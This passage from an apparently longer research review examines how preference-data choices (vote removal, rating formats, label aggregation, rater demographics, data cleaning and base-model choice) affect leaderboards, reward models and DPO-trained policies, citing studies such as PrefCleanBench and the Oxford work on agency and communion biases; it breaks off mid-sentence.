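| Dataset (human votes or game results) | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the data | Leader unchanged after random 1% deletion |
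|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% of runs |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% | 100% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 100% |

The Chatbot Arena result mainly reflects how close the top two models were. If losing a random 1% of the votes changes the leader in nearly a quarter of runs, the data never established which model was better. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after they took out all the runner-up's matches, and 63 votes, still only 0.1% of the total, after they took out those of the second- to fifth-placed models. Ranking models by whether their confidence intervals overlapped did not fully solve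 the problem, because removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

MT-bench was more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, mostly graduate students, while the other sites rely on the public for both questions and preferences. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gap between its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been wider. The study does not separate these explanations.

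An ordinary filter doesn't delete votes at random, nor does it choose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. It might well remove the two decisive votes, since GPT-5.1, when the team asked it to compare the responses, rated the losing one clearly more useful both times. But the same filter would also remove surprising losses by the rival model, and the two effects would partly cancel. A filter changes a ranking when the votes it removes favour one model more than the other. This could happen if, for example, an analyst drops very fast votes and one model tends to win those because its answers are short. An analyst can check by applying the filter and refitting, which takes seconds for a leaderboard.

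The result applies only partly to neural reward models. A leaderboard has one score per language model, and refitting it on the same votes always gives the same scores. A reward model scores individual responses through millions or billions of shared parameters, and removing two comparisons from 57,000 would probably have an effect too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. The search could still help with questions such as whether a reward model scores flattery above honest correction. If removing 0.1% of the comparisons reversed the answer, developers would know that a few unusual votes were responsible and could read them.

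### Asking for a score or a choice

The votes that remain after others are removed still depend on the interface used to collect them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in two formats. Half the pairs were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one format, the students rated each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or "none", and said how large the difference was. Two students judged each item, and each student judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

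Dsouza and Kovatchev then inferred each student's preference from their separate ratings and compared it with the student's direct choice. The two matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the student had no preference in one format but picked a winner in the other, and in the remaining 12% the preference reversed, so most mismatches involved ties. A five-point scale produces many equal ratings, and a student who gives two responses a 4 may still slightly prefer one when they appear side by side. An analyst who drops ties would lose different pairs depending on the format used.

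For comparison, two students who both chose directly between the responses agreed 59% of the time, about as often as a single student's judgments agreed across the two formats. After correction for chance agreement, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (0.50 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The format made little difference to overall agreement between students, so the study does not support the common belief that comparisons give more reliable labels than ratings. But the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters differed by at least three points, and the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. A team that discards contested pairs may lose pairs that would have looked clear in another format.

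The study cannot show how much of the mismatch is due to the format. No student judged the same items twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be the ordinary inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. With only two raters per item, the set of ambiguous items would also change if new raters used the same format. A cleaner design would have each rater judge the same items in both formats, then repeat one format.

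Older research gives some reason to expect a real effect. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding that people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher value on the one they turned down. They also cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option sharply changed the pattern of answers. Their own test of wording effects had 15 participants, too few to add much. About 13% of them changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

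PRISM's scores may also depend on which responses the interface showed together. Participants saw up to four responses at once in the opening turn, so a mediocre answer may have scored higher next to three poor ones than next to three good ones. Kirk and colleagues asked the 530 returning participants to rank four conversations and rate each from 0 to 100, and released the results. Researchers could use those data to count how often a person's ranking contradicts their own ratings. Because participants gave both in the same sitting, they had much less time to change their minds.

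## Training experiments that change how the data are processed

Removing raters or votes changes labels, but it may not change the model trained on them. Several teams have tested whether it does by processing the same judgments in different ways, training a model on each version and comparing the results.

### Combining ratings that disagree

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each. An uncensored language model wrote the answers to prompts about gender, sometimes under instructions to respond as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated each answer on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings in all.

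The team then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in toxicity from before to after training, pooled across the seven models.

| How the team combined the toxicity ratings | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
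| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues do not report the size of each training set, so the label counts are estimates from their other figures. They collected 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, about three per answer, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers. Requiring unanimity would leave about 260 answers, so the weak result for that rule may be due to a lack of data. Training a model on 260 answers chosen at random would show how much of the weakness comes from the smaller training set.

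The difference between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both rules give one label per answer. Majority voting did barely better than using a single rater, probably because three people choosing among five options often all give different ratings. If they answer 1, 2 and 4, for example, the rule picks one of the three at random.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their experiment is a good argument for using all the ratings, but it does not establish that minority views caused the improvement. Averaging three noisy ratings would also help if all the raters held the same view, because their errors would partly cancel.

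A larger drop in toxicity also does not necessarily mean that a model has learned the raters' values more accurately, since the raters may not have objected to everything that GPT-4o-mini rates as toxic. Training on the emotional-awareness ratings alone lowered toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on one rater's toxicity ratings. Much of the reduction may come from learning to prefer the kinder answers in this dataset, whichever ratings identify them.

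The rules may also have affected performance on a general-knowledge test. The largest model scored 56.9% before training, 59.4% after training on every rating, 53.3% after training on majority labels and 51.4% after training on unanimous ones. The other six models showed no consistent pattern.

To compare rating scales, the team merged the original five-point ratings into three categories or two. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. This measures the effect of discarding detail after collection, and people might answer differently if they saw only two options. The two-point version also had less data because it dropped every neutral rating. The reported p-values for the five-point scale's advantage are almost identical (0.0141 over two points and 0.0140 over three), although the advantage over three points is less than half as large. The paper calls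 the advantage over three points marginal, so 0.0140 may be a misprint.

The team varied one choice at a time, so their experiments could not show whether the best aggregation rule depends on the scale. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, give some reason to think it does. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used a few workers' answers to predict how a separate group had responded. One method took the share of workers who gave each answer and pulled it towards a prior estimate. The other was a trained model that could combine the answers in more complex ways. The methods performed about equally well when answers were reduced to two options. With five points, the trained model needed about 44% fewer workers to match the simpler method, and with 11 points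 about 54% fewer. They predicted survey answers and did not train a reward model, but the best aggregation rule could also depend on the scale in preference data.

### Changing who the raters are

Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers showed emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher for this trait than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Changing the group had no significant effect on the trait that the ratings did not cover.

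The groups had also rated the answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

But leniency alone should not affect DPO much, because DPO learns only from comparisons. The groups may have ranked some answers differently. Lenient raters may also have given many answers the top rating, so fewer pairs had a clear winner. Researchers could check by subtracting each group's average rating and counting how often the groups still order two answers differently.

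Training on women alone or men alone is the most extreme way to weight the two groups. If toxicity changes steadily between those extremes, no reweighting of men and women in this dataset would change it by more than about 0.035. Groups defined by behaviour, such as raters who usually side with the majority, could differ more. Raters also disagreed a good deal within each group, and weighting by group does not remove that disagreement. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

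Every participant rated five answers, so weighting judgments equally is the same as weighting raters equally, and the dataset cannot be used to test whether the choice matters. A direct test would need some raters who judged far more pairs than others, and would train reward models on the same judgments under each weighting.

Ali and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the training method. They compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With each method, they trained on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO.

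It is hard to tell how far this reflects the methods themselves. GRPO needs a reward for every new answer, and the paper's formula converts a human rating into a reward from 0 to 1. But people had not rated the answers the models wrote during training, and the paper does not explain how the team assigned rewards to them.

### Majority labels or every label

Ali and colleagues trained policies directly. *Diverging Preferences* reports a similar comparison for reward models. It fitted Bradley–Terry models to two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label as a separate example. It then measured each model's average confidence in the response that the model scored higher.

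| Held-out MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% | 69% |
| Most raters chose a tie | 66% | 58% |

Training on every label made the model less confident about both contested and agreed pairs. It was no less confident about contested pairs than about agreed ones, except on HelpSteer2, where the difference was small (68% against 72%). Accuracy changed little, from 66.3% with majority labels to 64.8% with every label on MultiPref, and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

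With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, training on every label would give equal scores to two responses that split raters 50–50. But a neural reward model scores new responses from their text alone, without any votes. It may score a longer or more detailed response higher by just as much when half the raters dislike long answers as when raters agree. Keeping every label preserves disagreement in the training data, but a model that gives each response a single score can't represent that disagreement separately.

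The alternative is to predict a distribution of scores. The researchers' "mean-variance" model gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the gap between two responses as normally distributed:

gap between A and B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

During training, the correlation ρ is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. A reward gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a strong preference. Training then matches the predicted probability of each label to the share of raters who chose it.

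Suppose the gap between two responses averages 0.2. If the gap's standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that about 65% of raters will choose a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will choose a tie, while 26% will strongly prefer A and 20% will strongly prefer B. A standard reward model that learned only the average gap of 0.2 would treat the two cases alike.

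The researchers tested whether the models could recognise contested pairs by calculating how often each one would pick out a contested pair when shown it beside an agreed pair. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The standard reward models scored 44% to 49%, and the mean-variance model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. A related model that predicted the full spread of one-to-five ratings scored 65% on HelpSteer2. These improvements are modest, and a team that used such a model to set aside contested pairs would still misclassify many of them.

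### Training on ties

When raters have to choose between answers they consider equal, a fitted Bradley–Terry model tends to understate the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this during training by modifying the DPO loss using the Rao–Kupper model of ties. They trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which records no ties. For a very small model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53% to between 56% and 60%, depending on how common they assumed hidden ties to be.

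The setting with the highest test accuracy implies that equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues used that setting to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The corrected model won 56% of the decided comparisons with Meta's Llama as the judge and 54% with Alibaba's Qwen.

The gain in accuracy is surprising, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and the correction widens the gap between two scores without changing which is higher. The gain probably comes from how the altered loss affects a small model's learning in a short training run, and it may not carry over to a large model.

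In a further experiment, Llama and Qwen, instead of people, marked which pairs in the dataset were ties. Llama marked 847 of roughly 160,000 pairs and Qwen marked 3,553. So few ties would hardly affect training, so Liu and colleagues built smaller datasets with a higher share of ties. The advantage of modelling ties explicitly grew with that share. With Llama's labels and Qwen as the judge, the tie-aware model won more than half of the decided comparisons once ties made up over 20% of the data.

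People who have a tie option may use it much more often than that. In the MultiPref test set used for *Diverging Preferences*, most raters called the two responses a tie in 141 of 500 pairs (28%). The tie rule could therefore matter a good deal in such a dataset, though it would barely matter for HH-RLHF with ties labelled by Llama.

The mean-variance model also learned from those human ties. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, compared with 53.3% for an earlier distributional model that ignored ties. But the earlier model also ignored the strength of preferences and treated the scores of the two responses as independent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ties. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels did almost as well as the mean-variance model, at 66.3%. A cleaner experiment would train one type of reward model on the same human votes three times, once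 dropping the ties, once counting them as half-wins and once modelling them as a third outcome.

### Removing or flipping suspect pairs

Many datasets contain only one label per pair, which leaves no disagreement to examine. Some teams instead use other models to find labels that look wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods fall into three families:

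- GPT-4o scores both answers, and the analyst acts on pairs where it prefers the rejected one.
- Reward models do the same, either by voting in a committee of six public models or through the score gap in models trained on the dataset itself.
- Simple measures of quality select the data, such as how complex a prompt is or how much it helps a language model predict the answer.

Most methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

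For each method and each of four datasets, Yeh and Li first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the resulting model's answers, and GPT-4o compared 200 of them with answers from a model trained on the uncleaned data. The GPT-4o comparisons were used to calculate a "win-tie rate", the share that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied.

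| Dataset | Average reward, uncleaned | Range across the 13 methods | Methods with a higher reward than no cleaning | Methods with a win-tie rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 3.97 to 7.29 | 8 | 11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.84 to 4.25 | 3 | 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 3.18 to 8.48 | 6 | 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.21 to 6.83 | 5 | 8 |

Cleaning helped in 22 of the 52 cases when judged by average reward, but seemed to help in 45 when judged by win-tie rate. In 24 cases, the cleaned model had a win-tie rate above 50% but a lower average reward than the uncleaned one.

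One reason for the conflict is how the evaluation handles ties. A win-tie rate counts every tie as a success, so two equally good models that tied on 30% of prompts and split the rest would each score 65% rather than 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%. Those scores could mean anything from a clear improvement to a slight loss, depending on how many comparisons were ties, and the paper doesn't report tie rates. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, left ties out of their win rates.

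Only one cleaning method gave a higher average reward than no cleaning on all four datasets. It removed a pair when more than half of the six reward models scored the rejected answer higher. Flipping the labels of the same pairs gave an average reward of 3.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 8.48 for removal. Across the five methods tested with both removal and flipping, removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons.

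Yeh and Li suggest a reason after reading 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data, and flipping the preference between two weak answers does not fix the prompt. Flipping also affects more than DPO, because it changes which answers the model imitates in the first stage of training.

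However, the same committee's results on PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain by data quality alone. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models marked as wrong halved the average reward to 3.27. Majority voting, which removes those pairs and some less clear-cut ones, raised it by a third to 8.48. Chance differences between training runs are one possible explanation. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, and they answer the conference checklist's question about error bars by citing results from other scoring models. Those results show how much the outcome depends on the scorer, but not how much it would change if the same model were trained again.

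The results also depended on the scoring model. On UltraFeedback, under a second scorer, the model trained on uncleaned data scored higher than all 13 alternatives, including committee removal. Three methods helped under the original scorer and three under a third scorer, but they were not the same three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a filter based on how well prompts predicted answers scored highest under the second scorer but slightly below no cleaning under the original.

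Using one reward model to judge a policy is also somewhat circular when other reward models have filtered the policy's training data. If public reward models share a bias toward long or cautious answers, the committee will remove pairs in which people chose otherwise, and the scoring model will give the resulting policy a high score. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. A team that wants to know what people prefer has particular reason for caution, because these methods remove or reverse human labels that conflict with the models' rankings.

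Committee removal usually still helped when Yeh and Li changed the training algorithm. With Llama 3 8B and eight algorithms, including DPO, it beat no cleaning on average reward in 30 of 32 cases. In one of the two exceptions, CPO on HelpSteer2, average reward fell sharply, from 6.92 without cleaning to 4.31 with it, yet the cleaned model's win-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 70.5%. With four other base models, committee removal helped in 11 of 16 cases, but each model had at least one dataset on which it did not help.

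The benchmark also shows that filtering a large dataset heavily can improve results. Two methods kept only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety. On Anthropic-HH, which has 160,800 training pairs, both had a higher average reward than training on all the data. This does not justify the unanimity rule in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, which left far fewer examples.

### The choice of filter rate

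Some of the cleaning methods require the analyst to choose what share of the data to treat as suspect. Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result for each dataset. Choosing the share this way is another degree of freedom, and it gave those methods four chances to do well, while committee removal had only one. Because the comparison favored those methods, committee removal's good results are somewhat more convincing.

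The meaning of "best" also varied. For two methods, the paper gives the results at every filter rate, so readers can check which rate the main comparison used. One of these methods ranks pairs by how much more the prompt helps predict one answer than the other. On Anthropic-HH, its win-tie rate was highest (73%) when it removed 30% of the data, but its average reward was highest (6.06) when it removed 10%. The main comparison uses the 30% version, whose average reward of 5.82 is lower than the 6.00 for the uncleaned data.

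The other method removes the pairs in which the chosen answer's reward exceeded the rejected answer's by the least. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its win-tie rate was highest when it removed 40% of pairs, and its average reward was highest when it removed 20%. The main comparison here uses the 20% version, which had the higher average reward.

Applying one criterion throughout changes how many methods seem to help:

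| How to choose the filter rate for these two methods | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Always by win-tie rate | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Always by average reward | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The counts are the number of methods, out of 13, with a higher average reward than no cleaning. They change by at most one per dataset, so the overall result is similar, but the conclusion about a single method could change. The first of the two methods beat no cleaning on two datasets as published, and would have beaten it on all four if Yeh and Li had always chosen the filter rate by average reward.

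### Which choices had the largest effects

Ali and colleagues measured several forks on one scale, which allows a direct comparison:

| Options compared | Difference in toxicity (0 to 1) | Similar amount of data? |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating or unanimous answers only | 0.203 | No |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | Yes |
| Average or majority label | 0.071 | Yes |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | No |
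| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Yes |
| Five-point or three-point scale | 0.017 | Yes |

The team's method of combining ratings mattered more than whether the raters were women or men. In PrefCleanBench, the largest gap came from the choice of whether to remove or flip the pairs a committee had flagged, although on UltraFeedback this choice changed the average reward by only 0.23.

The sizes of these effects cannot be compared between studies. A toxicity score has fixed endpoints, while a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero and scale, so a gap of 5.3 in average reward cannot be converted into points of toxicity. Even with a shared measure, the gap would depend on which options each team included. Without the four methods that used the committee, average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF would have ranged from 5.23 to 7.17 instead of 3.18 to 8.48.

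The experiments also measured outcomes at different stages of the process. Switching from majority labels to every label changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in *Diverging Preferences*, but made the reduction in toxicity about 50% larger in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. These results are compatible because accuracy ignores the size of score gaps, which affects how far training moves a policy, and because keeping every rating gave the second experiment about three times as many labels.

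Repeating training runs with different random seeds would provide a more useful common unit, because a team could divide the gap between two options by the typical gap between seeds, whatever the outcome measure. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Yeh and Li report the repeated runs needed to calculate this ratio. Their seven base models and four datasets help show whether an effect recurs, but a difference in one model on one dataset could still be due to the seed.

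## Training experiments that change the starting model

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so it already associates some answers with some questions before it is trained on human comparisons. If that training completely overwrote these associations, reward models trained on the same data from different base models would score answers alike. Several teams have tested whether this happens by training different base models on the same labels.

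### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Most tests of a reward model use answers somebody chose in advance, so they can miss differences nobody thought to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with exhaustive token search. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in a language model's fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2). They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the tokens by score.

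The researchers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens of ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained two of these models, one on each base, with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "freedom". The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama-based model.

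*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by the same Oxford-led group, reports that the base model, considered alone, accounts for 27% of the variance in how differently pairs of these models ranked the tokens. When the 2025 analysis added developer, size and position on the RewardBench accuracy leaderboard, leaderboard position accounted for most of the explained variance and the base model's contribution was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Ten models are too few to separate these factors. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth on the leaderboard, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion and all ranked between tenth and twentieth.

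### Words of agency and communion

To examine more than a few striking words, the 2026 study used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The team asked the same ten reward models 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the median ranks of agency and communion words.

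For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the difference does not come from one family scoring certain words highly whatever the question. That explanation was plausible because Christian and colleagues had found that most of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, even as answers to "the worst thing ever".

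The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the results are normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.67 versus 2.33 on average). Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

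A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which may mean that they score such words highly as answers in general, not that they treat authority as good.

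### Training on identical data

Because the public models differed in their data and training methods as well as their base models, the Oxford team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. In the run it followed most closely, on about 77,000 comparisons collected by the developer Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four snapshots and levelled off about a third of the way through. During training, the Gemma-based model began to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model began to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

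The team also varied the amount of data by using subsets of a larger collection, Unified Feedback, and added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B as a third base model.

| Base models compared | Training comparisons | Agency–communion gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed, then levelled off |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closed |
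| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, another developer's method | More than 630,000 | Remained |

The Qwen-based model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and on the Skywork data its lean seemed to grow during training. The pair in the last row were trained differently, with a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The penalty may also have preserved the base model's leanings, so this pair does not show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to overcome those leanings in an ordinary reward model.

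The threshold of 100,000 examples is also unreliable because it rests on a single pair of runs, and the team fixed its random seeds without reporting any repeats. Larger subsets were also trained for more steps. With two passes through the data in batches of 16, the largest subset took about 13,000 steps and the smallest about 1,600. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that extra steps alone would not close the gap, but training repeatedly on a small dataset for 13,000 steps would test this directly.

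The shared learning rate and training method may also matter. A single learning rate can suit one base model better than another. The team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's leanings.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If the lean comes from the base models, it should appear before any reward training. The Oxford team measured the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each agency or communion noun as an answer to the same questions. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

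The team then compared the two models across the whole vocabulary, using the log ratio of probabilities that serves as the reward in DPO. This formula works for any two language models. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, then log q − log p is, up to a constant and a scaling factor, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose "freedom" has p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, while a meaningless token has p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁸. The log ratios are 1.8 and 9.2, so the meaningless token scores far higher although neither model would ever produce it. The team therefore weighted each ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

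score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. To test the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority and confirmed that the score picked out those words.

In the comparison between the real Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest of 85,517 scores and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap tended to grow with size. Single tokens can be misleading because some are only parts of words. The tokens that Llama favoured included "Har" and "Friend", which could be the beginnings of the communion words "Harmony" and "Friendship". Their scores were only about an eighth of that for "Freedom", so they would not overturn the result.

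### Similar accuracy, different strengths

Developers usually compare base models by accuracy, if at all. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. They trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data, choosing the learning rate separately for each. In each size group, the best base model beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Any leaning that Llama models share may therefore be widespread because developers choose Llama out of habit, even though more accurate base models are available.

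*RewardBench 2* includes a near-tie between reward models trained from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same combined data. These are the best runs for each:

| Test | Qwen-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Staying on topic | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Equally good answers | 87.6 | 76.4 |
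| Average | 73.3 | 72.8 |

The two differ by about ten points on safety, which tests whether a model correctly scores refusals above or below compliance. A team that looked only at the average would treat them as interchangeable.

### Setting base models against random seeds

Retraining with a new random seed changes accuracy only slightly. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models with three random seeds and got accuracies of 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also reports mostly small variation over three runs. The seed is therefore unlikely to explain a ten-point difference on safety.

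Scores vary more across seeds than accuracy does. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, which removes any constant shift between models. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of that gap averaged 2.37 for chat but only 0.09 for reasoning (standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3). Questions about values, which the Oxford team studied, probably resemble chat more than reasoning, so seed variation may be large for them too.

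Those figures come from repeating the reward training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, and found that repeating the pretraining changes the results more. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run scored that answer higher than models from other runs did. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement among reward models, especially between those from different pretraining runs.

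The 21 pairings make it unlikely that pretraining seeds explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, because the same chance effect would have to recur across many models. Models in a family share much of their design and training data, so the pairings are not 21 independent tests, but that shared recipe is the more plausible cause. Nobody has isolated which part of the recipe is responsible for the difference in agency and communion. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) offers a suitable design. It follows social biases across ten pretraining seeds of one small language model and separately compares 25 mixtures of pretraining data. It finds that biases appear early in pretraining and then level off. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) addresses the later stage, repeating fine-tuning with three seeds before comparing the models' biases. The controlled runs with Llama,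 Gemma and Qwen also need to be repeated with several seeds.

### From single words to whole answers

People rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word answer, and a word's score may be a poor predictor of how a reward model scores a paragraph containing it. A reward model might score "freedom" highly as an answer for the greatest thing ever but give a low score to advice to put one's own freedom first. Base models could also differ on many dimensions besides agency and communion.

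Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured what a reward model has learned from full dialogues instead. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and then fitted a regression:

score = prompt effect + sum of (coefficient × feature present) + error

The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two texts in a pair share. Each coefficient estimates how much a feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. The team applied this method to two small reward models, only one of which had trained on HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 without that training and 2.09 with it, while the coefficient for eloquence was 1.40 without it and 0.81 with it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a harmless text would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 30% of the time in the model without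 HH-RLHF training and 89% of the time in the model with it.

Even after that training, the model scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels often disagreed with the human choice in those pairs too, which suggests that some human labels were noisy or ambiguous. But features such as helpfulness and eloquence tend to occur together, and any bias in GPT-4 Turbo's labels carries over into the coefficients.

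Revel and colleagues did not compare base models, but researchers could do so by running the regression on the Oxford team's public reward models. Dividing each model's scores by their spread beforehand would put the coefficients on a common scale.

There is already some evidence that the base model affects scores for full answers. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they had trained on.

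### What reaches the policy

The Oxford team argues that the highest-scoring words matter most because a policy in training moves towards them. It did not train a policy to check. In theory, the policy that maximises the penalised score satisfies

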